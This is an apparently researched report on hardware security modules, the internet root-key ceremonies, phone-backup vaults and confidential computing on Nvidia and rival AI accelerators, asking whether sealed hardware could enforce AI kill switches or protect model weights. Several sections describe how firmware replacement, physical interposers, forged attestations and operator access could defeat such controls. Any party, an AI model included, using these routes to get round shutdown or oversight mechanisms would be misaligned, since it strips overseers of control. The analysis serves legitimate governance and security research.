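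The argument about incentives is convincing, but two bad approvals are too few to show how often laboratories are lenient with their clients. Drimer and colleagues never saw the reports, so they could not tell whether the evaluators missed the problem or misjudged how hard it was to exploit. They also suggest a different explanation, that the requirements may have been impossible for any cheap, compact terminal to meet. In that case, an honest laboratory would have had to fail every product on the market.

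As a remedy, Drimer and colleagues proposed a reward for each vulnerability found in products on which the public has to rely. It would be $10,000 or $100,000, depending on the level of the evaluation. The bodies that license the laboratories would pay it, which would give them a reason to discipline careless laboratories. Drimer and colleagues said theirs was the first open evaluation of any of the more than 200 types of terminal that had been on sale in Europe.

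The FIPS programme has the same basic arrangement, with a government review added. Even more would depend on this arrangement if it were used to certify sealed AI accelerators. Regulators, foreign governments and the public would rely on the seal, while the chip vendor or the operator would pay for the test and might prefer a seal with a gap in it. Outsiders would also struggle to check the result, because they cannot buy such hardware for $20.

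### A fault in the software behind the sensors

HSMs also get little independent scrutiny. Ledger, a cryptocurrency wallet maker, attributes this to their price and to owners keeping them in secure locations. Two members of Ledger's security team examined an HSM and found several vulnerabilities within a few weeks (Bédrune and Campana, 2019, *Everybody be cool, this is a robbery!*). Ledger later counted 14 vulnerabilities.

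The HSM was a plug-in server card certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 3. The vendor also sold it as a network appliance, which Bédrune and Campana expected to work in much the same way but did not own to test. They did not name the product. *A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019), a memo from CERT-EU, the EU institutions' computer security team, reported that Gemalto had confirmed the HSM was the SafeNet ProtectServer PSI-E2/PSE2.

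An attacker needed to run a program on the server that held the card, but needed no HSM password or special server privileges. Bédrune and Campana do not say how much their work cost, but an operator could easily get the access they describe because it controls its own servers.

The break exposed everything in the HSM, including the administrators' credentials. The sensors offered no protection, even though the designers had connected them to the right key. The card encrypted its stored secrets under this one key and kept it in memory that the sensors would erase if someone moved or opened the HSM. But the card's software had to read the key every time it used a stored secret, so Bédrune and Campana could read it too once they had their own code running on the card.

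They also found that only software separated the HSM's users from each other. The HSM could hold keys for several customers, but it encrypted them all with the same key, which did not depend on anyone's password. Parts of the software appeared to be more than ten years old, and the card lacked common protections that make faults harder to exploit. IBM had designed the 4758's ratchet to limit the damage from such faults.

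Another flaw, a mistake in the card's signature check, allowed an attacker to install firmware that Gemalto had never signed. Malicious firmware could survive later updates, so an owner who installed the official fix might still have a compromised HSM. CERT-EU considered it plausible that HSMs in critical infrastructure already contained similar back doors.

This matters for a kill switch that works by command. If the firmware carries out the deletion, anyone who has replaced the firmware can make it report success while keeping the key. The sensors in the casing might still work, but an operator who controls the firmware has no reason to open the casing.

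Gemalto fixed the reported flaws quickly and let the researchers test the new firmware before its release. Bédrune and Campana found the fixes sufficient, except that an attacker could still reinstall an older version of the firmware and use its flaws to install something else.

Entrust, a rival vendor, soon assured its customers that they were safe. In *Entrust response to SSTIC HSM security vulnerability*, Surdhar (2019) wrote that Entrust's nShield HSMs accept only signed firmware, block downgrades to vulnerable versions and isolate customers' own programs from the core of the device. The last two measures address real weaknesses in the ProtectServer, but signed firmware is a weaker argument because the ProtectServer required it too. Surdhar cited Entrust's own investigation and was writing to customers who might have been about to switch suppliers.

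### Advisories from 2025 and 2026

Weaknesses of all these kinds still turn up in current products. In August 2025 Entrust published an advisory about its nShield appliances, which are servers with an HSM card inside, after penetration testers got into the outer server. Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory, published August 28, 2025* (2025) stresses that the testers did not reach the HSM card or its keys, that the attack requires physical access, and that a software update prevents it.

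The public vulnerability records give more reason to doubt the tamper protection of the outer case. *CVE-2025-59703* (2025), in the database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, says that someone with physical access could open the appliance without leaving tamper evidence. It rates the flaw at 9.1 out of 10. NIST's *CVE-2025-59702* says that an attacker with both physical access and elevated privileges could falsify tamper events. Both records list later software versions as unaffected, although new software cannot make a physical seal harder to remove.

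Entrust responded much as IBM did in 2001, saying that the appliances belong in physically secure environments, as the FIPS standards and its own recommendations require. That is reasonable advice for a bank worried about burglars, but an operator that wants to deceive an inspector already has access to the room. It would benefit most from opening the case without a trace or adding a false entry to the tamper record.

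INCIBE's *CVE-2025-13375* (2026), published on 4 February, describes a flaw in IBM's CCA that could let a user run commands with elevated privileges without logging in. The flaw scores 9.8 out of 10 for severity. In its advisory, IBM lists the affected software for its 4769 and 4770 cards and recommends an immediate upgrade. ADGM, the financial centre in Abu Dhabi, told firms to look for versions 7.5.53 and 8.4.84 or later.

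The 4770 is the Level 4 successor to the 4758, so after 25 years the software is still weaker than the casing that protects it. The 2001 flaw was in the CCA's specification, which the software followed correctly, whereas IBM classes the new flaw as software running with more privileges than it needs. In its advisory, IBM rates the possible damage to confidentiality as high but does not state that anyone could extract keys.

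TPMs, the small security chips found in most PCs, have a similar problem. This year CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, described a flaw in the TPM reference code. A privileged user with access to the chip's commands can measure how long certain decryptions take, and the timing leaks information. Tamper sensors cannot detect this kind of measurement.

One recent case involved no attacker. In October 2026 it emerged that eight root certificates of the certificate authority eMudhra had private keys that were easy to guess. According to OpenNET's *Проблемные корневые сертификаты eMudhra были сгенерированы в HSM и прошли независимый аудит* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's statement, eMudhra had generated them at a public ceremony in April 2025, in HSMs certified at FIPS 140-2 Level 3. An error while the HSMs were encrypting and decrypting the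 keys for transfer produced a second set of keys with almost all of their digits set to zero, and the certificates used that set.

The keys had one byte of randomness instead of 48, which leaves 256 possibilities, few enough to make the keys worthless. eMudhra says that the certificates passed an independent audit, and that nobody recognised the fault because the private keys never leave the HSM in readable form. eMudhra had not yet found the cause.

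Key deletion works only if nobody can guess the key afterwards. If an HSM had encrypted a model's weights with a key like eMudhra's, anyone with the encrypted file could have decrypted it in at most 256 attempts, even if every device had detected the intrusion and wiped itself on time.

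## Keys guarded against their own custodians: the internet root key and phone-backup vaults

A company that runs its own HSM can appoint every officer who guards it, so splitting duties among employees does little to restrain the company. Some organisations have accepted limits on themselves. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names and addresses, brings in outsiders whenever it uses its most important key. Apple and Google run phone-backup vaults, and their own engineers cannot change the vaults' software without destroying the secrets inside. In each case, the organisation gave up some of its ability to repair, replace or patch the equipment.

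### The internet's root key

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. The DNSSEC extension adds digital signatures so that a resolver, the server that looks up names for users, can reject forged answers. Each level vouches for the keys of the level below, and the root key is at the top. *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026) calls it the single trust anchor for DNSSEC. Someone who copied the root key and could also intercept a resolver's traffic could pass off forged addresses as genuine.

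IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root key, usually takes it out of a safe only four times a year to sign a set of short-term keys, according to its schedule, *Root KSK Ceremonies*. Verisign, which maintains the root zone, uses those keys to sign the zone's data for the next three months. The root key can therefore stay in the safe nearly all the time, but a key that decrypts a model's weights every time a machine restarts could not. A quorum could likewise approve AI chips for a quarter at a time, but it could not change its decision until the quarter ended.

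### Who holds what

ICANN keeps the root key at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California, each with a complete set of equipment. One safe at each site holds the HSMs and the encrypted backups. Another holds the cards that activate the HSMs, locked in safe deposit boxes. The rules, in IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), divide control as follows:

| People | What they hold | How many must act |
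|---|---|---|
| Seven crypto officers for each site | A metal key to a deposit box | Three of the seven, to activate an HSM |
| Seven recovery share holders | One share each of the secret that protects the backups | Five of the seven, to restore the root key if every HSM fails |
| ICANN staff | The buildings, the safes, the HSMs and the backups | At least two whenever critical equipment is out of its protected storage |

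The officers and share holders must come from separate organisations with no affiliation to ICANN or Verisign. Once a year, each share holder has to prove that they still have their share.

At a ceremony, the officers unlock their boxes and insert their cards into the HSM one at a time. A quorum of them must stay in the room while the HSM is active. Staff use a digital fingerprint to check that they have the right request from Verisign, then sign it and send back the result. They follow a script published beforehand. ICANN broadcasts the event and keeps separate footage for auditors. Small departures from the script are common. One crypto officer, writing for LACNIC, the Latin American internet address registry, described the April 2025 ceremony as the first in two years without any.

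Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy, so anyone who can open three boxes can use the cards. ICANN keeps the boxes in its own safe, in its building, next to its HSMs.

ICANN can sign without the officers in an emergency, although according to early design slides hosted by Registro.br, Brazil's domain registry, it cannot sign anything without three of the seven. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), when the officers cannot attend and the current signatures are about to expire, staff film themselves, drill open the deposit boxes if they have no other way in, and sign. If they cannot reach either site, they make a temporary root key in another HSM elsewhere.

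The outside officers thus act more like a tamper-evident seal than a lock. They make it very hard for ICANN, or a few of its employees, to use the key secretly. IANA's policy also emphasizes detection, describing "undetected theft, tampering, or unauthorized use" of the key as completely unacceptable. If ICANN decided to break the rules openly, the officers could only object. That is probably enough for ICANN, which depends on the trust of the network operators who rely on its key. An AI developer that had decided to ignore a shutdown order might not care if outsiders saw it do so on film.

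To bind such a developer, the outsiders would have to take home something that the developer could not replace by force, as ICANN's recovery share holders do. Fewer than five shares reveal nothing about the secret, so drilling the boxes would not help ICANN restore a backup. But ICANN could manage without the share holders by making a new root key and asking the world to trust it. A developer cannot remake a trained model so easily, so shares held outside the company would restrain it more than they restrain ICANN, if it had no other copy of the weights.

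The thresholds also make it easier to keep the system running than to stop it. Any three of the seven officers at a site can activate an HSM, so five would have to refuse to stop a ceremony there, and ten of the 14 would have to refuse to stop both sites. Recovery requires five of the seven share holders, so any three can block it. A designer who wanted outsiders to be able to stop a model would need a high threshold for running it, and would have to accept that a few illnesses or cancelled flights could also stop it.

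Two kinds of insider could still compromise the key. Three officers conspiring with the staff could use it in any way the HSM allows, but they would have to do so on camera or disable the cameras. The HSM's manufacturer is harder to watch, because the people in the room see only a sealed device and what its software displays, and they cannot tell whether that software has weakened or leaked the key.

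### A broken safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, ICANN's staff found during routine maintenance that they could not open one of the safes. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) attributed the problem to a faulty security mechanism and said the contents were not at risk. ICANN considered moving the ceremony to Culpeper, but first discussed a repair plan with the outside representatives.

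The repair began on Friday morning. On Saturday, Davies (2020) announced in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that workers had opened the safe and were fitting a new lock. The ceremony took place about three days late, which did no harm because Verisign did not need the new signatures until April.

The pandemic was a more serious test. In April 2020, ICANN's board warned of a "high risk of widespread outages" if it could not get enough people into one room. In the worst case, parts of the internet could stop working in July, according to *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says* (Murphy, 2020). The Register (2020) reported that ICANN considered drilling the deposit boxes, but the trouble with the safe in February had made that less attractive.

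Instead, four of the outside representatives sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN's staff, who acted in their place, as Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) explains. The staff produced signatures covering nine months instead of three. The next ceremony, in February 2021, also covered nine months, so ICANN held three ceremonies in the 18 months from April 2020 instead of the usual six or seven.

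Signing so far ahead weakened another safeguard. IANA normally forbids signatures that expire more than 180 days in the future, so the officers' approval runs out within about half a year. On 7 April 2020, 16 days before the ceremony, IANA revised its rules to allow extra signatures in an emergency. ICANN keeps the extra signatures and releases them as Verisign needs them. An officer who changed their mind in the summer of 2020 could not have withdrawn their consent until the following year.

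These were sensible decisions, and ICANN announced them in advance, but they meant that one organisation held the HSMs, the cards and the officers' keys for a day. Under the current emergency procedure, ICANN's executives approve a plan for extra signatures, and the committee that oversees the key's rules is only notified. An AI operator under an outside quorum would reasonably want a similar exception, because a popular model cannot go offline whenever a custodian is ill, but someone other than the operator would need to decide what counts as an emergency.

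### A key that could not leave its maker's devices

ICANN's original HSMs, a model called the Keyper, were certified at Level 4 of FIPS 140-2. Their tamper sensors relied on a built-in battery. In a notice that DNS-OARC (2015) circulated to DNS operators, ICANN explained that the battery should last ten years from manufacture and could not be replaced separately. ICANN therefore had to buy new HSMs to keep the sensors working.

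IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (April 2023) announced that the manufacturer of the Keyper, the hardware security module holding the root key, was leaving the business and would not offer a successor. The Keyper had no function for moving the key to another vendor's device. This restriction had helped stop ICANN's own staff from exporting the key to a device they controlled, but it now also prevented ICANN from moving the key to a replacement.

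ICANN bought spare units and looked for another supplier. Two weeks after the announcement, it also generated a new root key in the old HSMs, partly to keep its options open, but never put that key into use. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) instead proposed generating another root key in a new device, the Thales Luna USB HSM 7, and getting every validating resolver on the internet to switch to that key.

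The Luna was still awaiting certification at Level 3 of FIPS 140-3 when ICANN chose it, so ICANN had to relax its own requirement for Level 4. ICANN pointed out that Level 4's active tamper monitoring needs constant power, and that a long-life battery can be a single point of failure. It also argued that if an intruder reached the HSMs, ICANN would respond the same way whichever level the devices met.

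ICANN, one of the best-known users of tamper response, has thus decided that it can do without the strictest form. Its argument is reasonable for a signing key, because ICANN can replace a key it suspects has been stolen, and the stolen copy loses its value as resolvers stop trusting it. But nobody can revoke stolen weights, which run just as well after their owner discovers the theft. An AI developer should therefore be slower than ICANN to give up sensors that erase the key before a thief reaches it.

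The Luna also uses one key both to authorise use and to encrypt backups, whereas the Keyper had a separate key for each. As a result, the credentials for Culpeper and El Segundo are identical, and only the deposit-box keys tie an officer to one site. ICANN judged its physical controls good enough to allow this.

ICANN hopes that the next change will be easier. Aaron noted on an ICANN mailing list that Thales had used the same type of credential across several generations of its HSMs, so ICANN could probably move to a newer Thales model with much less work. If Thales left the market, ICANN would still need a new root key, but it would have a tested plan and probably more time. ICANN therefore depends on Thales more than it would if it could move the key freely.

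In one respect, changing vendors would be riskier for an AI developer than for ICANN, which can create a new root key without revealing the old one. A developer whose weights are encrypted under a vendor's device key has to keep the same weights, so either the weights or the key that decrypts them must move from the old device to the new one. An insider may be able to misuse that transfer if the old devices allow it, but if they don't, the developer could lose the model when the vendor discontinues the product line.

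### Replacing and deleting the root key

ICANN generated the new root key in Culpeper in April 2024, copied it to El Segundo in July, and first published it in the root zone on 11 January 2025. Resolvers that update automatically must see a new key for 30 days before they trust it. By July 2026, ICANN reported that over 95 percent of the resolvers that report which keys they trust had accepted the new key. The old key had been in use since 2018, about eight years, although IANA's policy assumes five. ICANN attributed the delay to the pandemic and the change of HSM.

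The switch took place on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the switch had gone to plan but said it was still assessing reports that some systems had been affected, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. ICANN intends to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

Deleting the old key will take longer. The Culpeper site is due to delete its copies on 29 April 2027, according to IANA's schedule, and El Segundo is to follow in the third quarter under ICANN's plan. Last time, the sites deleted their copies in May and August 2019, finishing ten months after resolvers switched to the newer key. Each site has at least two HSMs and two backups, so somebody has to account for at least eight copies.

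This is what deliberate deletion involves when the custodians want it to succeed and have carefully recorded every copy. A tamper sensor triggers deletion of only the copy in its own device. ICANN also treats a key as compromised if it loses track of a backup in transit between the sites, and will not put that key into service. The equivalent rule for AI would treat a model as impossible to delete once anyone had lost track of a single copy.

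### Apple's vault for saved passwords

Phone makers have to protect backups with a passcode, which is much weaker than a random key. A six-digit passcode has a million possible values, and a computer holding the encrypted backup could soon try them all. The company's own staff are well placed to do this because they run the data centre. Apple therefore uses clusters of HSMs to store the records that users need to recover their saved passwords, and the HSMs limit the number of guesses.

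In the recovery process described in Apple's *Platform Security* guide, the user's device proves that the user knows the code without sending it to Apple. Each HSM in the cluster checks separately that the user has guesses left, and the cluster releases the record only if a majority agree. After several wrong guesses, the user has to call Apple's support staff for permission to continue. After the tenth wrong guess, the cluster permanently destroys the record. Ten random guesses at a six-digit code have a one in 100,000 chance of success, although a thief who knows the owner's birthday may have a better chance if the code is based on it.

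Anyone who could rewrite the firmware could remove the limit. Apple says it has destroyed the administrator cards needed to change it. Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, told the Black Hat conference in 2016 that the company had put the cards through a blender. If anyone tries to change the firmware or reach the cluster's private key, the cluster deletes that key. Apple then notifies everyone whose record has become unreadable, and they can enrol again.

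Such a drastic response is acceptable because most users still have their passwords on a phone. Only users who had already lost every device would lose their passwords permanently.

Apple gave up the ability to patch a cluster in service. If someone found a fault like those Gemalto fixed in the ProtectServer with new firmware, it would remain until Apple built another cluster and got users' devices to enrol with it. Replacing thousands of sealed accelerators would cost a developer much more than replacing a few racks of HSMs.

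Destroying the cards stops the data centre's administrators and Apple's future managers. Apple could not comply with a court order to change the guess limit on an existing cluster. Destroying the cards does not stop the manufacturer of the HSMs or the engineers who wrote the firmware before the cards were destroyed. Apple also writes the software on the phone, where the user types the code, and a dishonest update could record the code.

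Outsiders have to take Apple's word for much of this. ICANN broadcasts its ceremonies, but the public did not watch Apple make, count and destroy its cards. One forgotten duplicate could defeat the protection. A regulator relying on destroyed credentials for an AI kill switch would need witnesses from the creation of the first card onward.

### Google's vault and the passcode rule

Google introduced a similar vault for Android backups in 2018. *Google and Android have your back by protecting your backups* (Kensinger, 2018) describes how the phone generates a random key for the backup, encrypts it using the owner's screen-lock code, and encrypts the result again for a Titan security chip in Google's data centre. The chip releases the key only to someone who proves they know the code, and blocks access permanently after too many wrong guesses. Nobody can update the chip's firmware without erasing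 its contents.

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to audit the system. According to Kensinger, the auditors approved of the design process and the code quality, and Google quickly fixed the problems they found. Google chose and paid its auditor, just as the makers of payment terminals did, but it published the results so other experts can check them.

The ban on updates also makes an audit more useful. A vendor can normally replace audited firmware the next day, but Google would have to erase the chip first, so an audited version stays in place for as long as the secrets do. That helps only if somebody has confirmed that the chips in the data centre are running the version NCC Group examined. Any mistake the auditors missed also stays in place.

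Google had already applied a more flexible rule to its Pixel 2 phone, whose security chip checks the owner's passcode and limits how fast anyone can guess it. The chip accepts only firmware that Google has signed. In *Insider Attack Resistance*, Willden (2018), of Google's Android security team, worried that criminals or others could trick or coerce the people with access to the signing key. Google therefore made the chip refuse new firmware unless someone enters the owner's passcode. A technician can force an update without the passcode, for instance to refurbish a returned phone, but this wipes the secrets needed to decrypt the owner's data.

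IBM had given customers a similar option with the 4758, which could destroy a customer's secrets if IBM installed firmware the customer had not approved. Google made this protection standard and let owners approve firmware by entering their passcode, which they already do to unlock the phone. Google gave up less than Apple did, because an owner can still approve a patch. It lost only the ability to patch the chip in a locked phone without erasing the data, whether for an owner who has forgotten the passcode or for the police.

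The rule protects a lost or stolen phone. It does much less for a phone in daily use, because the owner can't tell a malicious update from a good one and will enter the passcode for either. It also doesn't help if the original firmware was malicious, so the owner still has to trust Google.

If sealed AI accelerators followed the same rule, the difficulty would be choosing who holds the passcode. A phone's owner wants the secrets to stay safe, and a thief does not know the code. But if the operator of an AI model held the code, it could approve firmware that removed its own restrictions. Someone else would have to hold it, with the expertise to examine each update and the independence to refuse it.

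## Confidential computing on today's AI accelerators

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already have several features of an HSM. Each GPU has its own built-in key, runs security firmware only if Nvidia has signed it, and can prove its identity remotely. The GPUs do not appear to have sensors that delete keys when someone tampers with them.

Nvidia sells these features as confidential computing, which means running software in a hardware-isolated area designed to keep out even the machine's administrator. A company that rents GPUs in someone else's data centre can use it to hide its model from the data centre's operators. Intel and AMD had offered it on ordinary processors for years. Nvidia's H100 became the first GPU to support it in 2023, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, an early 2026 policy blog post by elsiejang1. Nvidia had started the research because one customer asked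 for the feature.

### How weights reach an Nvidia GPU

Nvidia leaves much of the design undocumented. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed it for the H100 by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the chip and comparing them with Nvidia's patents.

Nvidia burns a unique key into each GPU's fuses during manufacture. Only a security processor inside the chip can read this key, and nobody can change it. When the GPU starts, code in permanent memory checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it, and the checks continue for each later piece. The GPU then combines its built-in secret with measurements of the firmware to derive a second key, which signs its attestation reports.

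The GPU cannot provide confidential computing by itself. It needs a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the server's main processor encrypts so that administrators cannot read it. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. Loading a model then takes five steps:

1. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive session keys from it to protect the traffic between them. An H100 uses 44 of these keys.
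2. The virtual machine follows the GPU's certificates back to Nvidia and asks an Nvidia server whether any of them has been revoked.
3. The GPU sends a signed report containing 64 measurements of its firmware and settings, and the virtual machine compares them with values that Nvidia publishes.
4. The model's owner checks this evidence, together with a similar report from the main processor, and sends the key that decrypts the weights.
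5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with a session key and leaves them in shared memory. The GPU fetches them and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory.

A firewall in the chip keeps the server's administrators out of that region and away from most of the GPU's control registers. When Gu and colleagues scanned about 4.2 million register locations, 1,042 still returned values, and Nvidia has not published what most registers do. The researchers also found that some information about commands crossed the link unencrypted, and they reported their findings to Nvidia.

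For a kill switch, the fourth step matters most, because that is where somebody can refuse to release the key. But the owner of the weights makes that decision, and the GPU will run any model in its ordinary mode without these checks. The arrangement can therefore restrain a data-centre company that has never had a readable copy of the weights, but not a developer running its own model on its own servers, which would be granting the key to itself.

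### Later Nvidia chips and their rivals

Large models need several GPUs working together. In the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, Nvidia encrypts the link to the main processor but not the faster links between GPUs, because encrypting them would reduce performance too much. The next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts the links between GPUs.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much confidential mode slows a server with eight B200 GPUs. It reduced throughput by about 1 to 3 percent when running a model and by 10 to 13 percent when training one. Standard serving software could lose 30 to 40 percent of its throughput until the researchers reconfigured it. They work for the company Confidential.ai, and they measured only performance and assumed that the security works.

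Until now, the delay added by confidential computing has been a good reason to leave it off, but it no longer is if others can match these figures. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) put the delay at 10 to 20 percent in *CloakLM* and wrote that most models in service run without the protection.

Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protected area to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. An Nvidia executive called it the "first rack-scale Trusted Execution Environment", according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. "Environment" here means a boundary that the chips enforce, and does not imply a sealed cabinet.

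Nvidia's rivals were behind in early 2026, when elsiejang1 compared them using public documentation:

| Accelerator | Protection on the accelerator | Protection around it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell | Isolated memory region, attestation | Encrypted link to a confidential virtual machine |
| AMD Instinct | No isolated area of its own | Can use an encrypted link to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor |
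| Google TPUv7 | Root of trust and secure boot, but no confidential computing | Confidential virtual machines on the main processor |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | No memory encryption comparable to Nvidia's protection | Amazon's Nitro system isolates customers and can check software before anyone decrypts the weights |

At a workshop in October 2025, a Google representative confirmed that TPUs lacked their own confidential computing and said that more demand might get it onto the roadmap. Differences between chips matter because one developer may use several kinds. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, so a rule that released weights only to accelerators with their own confidential computing would have excluded much of its hardware.

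### Kilobytes of keys, gigabytes of weights

A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, over 20 million times the 8.5 kilobytes that held the first IBM 4758's most important secrets. The 1 TB model from the earlier example would fit on a server with eight B200s, at 125 GB per GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second on the encrypted link to one GPU, so if all eight links ran at that speed, loading would take about 13 seconds. The weights then stay in GPU memory for as long as the service runs, which can be weeks.

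Deleting the key does not affect this working copy, so a tamper response would also have to clear the GPU's memory before an intruder could read it or cut power to the circuit that clears it.

The H100 already has some of what a chip would need to delete its keys on tampering. According to Gu and colleagues, its security processor can trigger a reset that deletes all the session keys and wipes the GPU's memory before the server can read it. But they describe no sensor that would trigger the reset when someone opens the server or drills into the chip.

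The weights are also readable while they are in memory. Jain and colleagues write that on both Hopper and Blackwell, Nvidia's protection controls who may read the memory but leaves the stored values unencrypted, because the chip needs the weights constantly and encryption would slow it down. Sources disagree about Blackwell, however. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says the B100 encrypts its memory, and Asad and Grunseid also describe the weights in GPU memory as encrypted, but neither paper tested this. Encryption would help against someone who probed the memory chips, but the computing cores would still need readable numbers.

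Jain and colleagues propose scattering the weights around the memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. They aim only to make theft more difficult, and they assume the attacker does not control the server's operating system, although an operator usually does.

The sensors in IBM's 4758 could erase its private key, but the key in Nvidia's H100 is stored in fuses, which survive a power cut, and there is no documented way to erase it. A valid signature from an H100 shows that Nvidia made the chip and that it started with approved firmware. Unlike a 4758's signature, it is therefore not evidence that nobody has opened the device or attached something to the board.

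No public documentation for a shipping AI accelerator appears to describe a physical tamper response that deletes keys. As elsiejang1 points out, the research organisation RAND noted in 2024 that GPU confidential computing lacked protection against physical attacks. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD is adding physical protection to the back of some of its silicon, but the news appears to concern Versal Gen 2, a line of programmable chips, not its Instinct accelerators. Petrie and Aarne would put tamper sensors in an enclosure around the accelerator.

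The chip's packaging provides some tamper resistance. The memory sits in the same package as the GPU, under dense layers of wiring, and Gu and colleagues think that probing it would be difficult and would probably destroy the chip. The main processor's memory is an easier target because it sits on separate modules that anyone with access to the server can unplug.

### Three attacks in 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the confidential computing that Intel and AMD build into their processors. All three used a small device fitted between the processor and its memory. The attacker needed physical access to the server and control of its software, which an operator normally has.

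| Attack | Equipment cost | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Secrecy of protected data on Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Attestation by SGX, Intel's older system for protecting individual programs, on DDR4 servers |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Attestation by Intel's SGX and TDX, and secrecy of keys inside an AMD confidential virtual machine, on newer DDR5 servers |

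A team led by KU Leuven developed Battering RAM and stressed that the attack requires only limited access to the motherboard. In 2024 the team had found a related weakness, which Intel and AMD fixed in software. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers confirmed no software or firmware update could help against Battering RAM.

WireTap took under 45 minutes to obtain a signing key, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. With the key, the researchers could forge attestations that Intel's own verification software accepted. They used one to join the test version of a blockchain network, which then sent them the secret its members share. They recommended that such networks stop admitting unknown machines based on attestation alone.

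*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, weakened the case for confidential GPUs the most. Earlier work had put the cost of the necessary equipment at around $170,000. The *TEE.fail* team built theirs from second-hand parts and judged that a hobbyist could do the same. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers that Intel's system rated as trusted. Anyone with such a key can sign a false statement that a confidential virtual machine is running.

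The researchers passed Nvidia's check without breaking its chip. They presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own, then ran GPU workloads with no protection. In the loading sequence above, the owner in step four would see valid evidence and send the key to a machine whose operator could read everything.

Chuang and colleagues trace the weakness to the growth of protected memory. Intel's earlier version for PCs protected up to 512 MB and used stronger encryption. To protect 1 TB on a server, Intel adopted a simpler method that lacks some of the older guarantees. Intel told the researchers that an update could not change this on existing processors. An HSM designer with only a few kilobytes to protect can avoid this compromise, but a designer protecting an AI model will find that difficult.

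### An attacker outside the threat model

Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the new research did not change its earlier position that such physical attacks were outside its threat model, the list of attackers a product is supposed to withstand. AMD gave the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no mitigations. Intel had also urged customers to protect their machines physically after the earlier Battering RAM attack.

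AMD has been more flexible when it could issue a fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needed physical access and fell outside the company's threat model, but AMD still released updated firmware for it in December 2025.

The vendors' position, like Entrust's advice about its appliances, is reasonable for most customers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that these attacks require someone to install a device on the machine and that guarded data centres make this harder.

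But the guards work for the operator. Confidential computing therefore relies on the operator to protect the hardware, even though it treats the operator's software as hostile. Chuang and colleagues found the same contradiction in blockchain projects, which used confidential computing specifically to avoid trusting whoever ran the machines.

AI developers have similar plans. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a design for running models confidentially. The design assumes attackers completely control every machine in the system, as elsiejang1 describes. It could also protect American models in foreign data centres, where a government might compel local staff to help. Staff who are allowed to replace a faulty memory module have the physical access that the 2025 attacks needed.

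The operator has other advantages over a thief. It can take a server of its choice out of service for a month and blame a hardware fault, and it can buy an identical server to practise on. The cost of a $1,000 device or a ruined server would do little to deter an operator trying to steal a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

### New attacks and partial fixes in 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), published in September, describes an attack that uses a device made from $159 of parts. The attacker needs physical access to the server once, for a few minutes, and can do the rest through software. On Intel processors, the team could read a victim's confidential virtual machine and make a malicious one pass attestation as a trusted one. The device could also interfere with protected machines on AMD processors. The researchers, from KU Leuven, ETH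 Zurich, Durham University and Google, say an attacker might get access as a data-centre insider, by tampering with equipment in the supply chain, or through legal compulsion.

Other attacks this year did not require physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes how the software that manages an AMD server can read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* shows a different way for privileged software to recover data from such machines. Both attacks are within the scope of AMD's SEV-SNP, which exists to keep out the software that manages the server. GPU customers are exposed too. Gu and colleagues ran their H100s with AMD processors and SEV-SNP, a setup that relies on the processor to protect the weights before they reach the GPU.

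In response to the physical attacks, some services have started checking where a server is. According to Chuang and colleagues, a service can either verify that the hardware is in a secure cloud data centre or accept only individual processors that someone has confirmed are in a safe place. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for its own machines, so that a customer relies on the organisation as well as the chip vendor.

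Attestation alone does not provide this. It identifies the software on a machine but not the machine's location, and researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that an attacker can exploit this gap. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a customer can verify a legitimate server and still send encrypted data to a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

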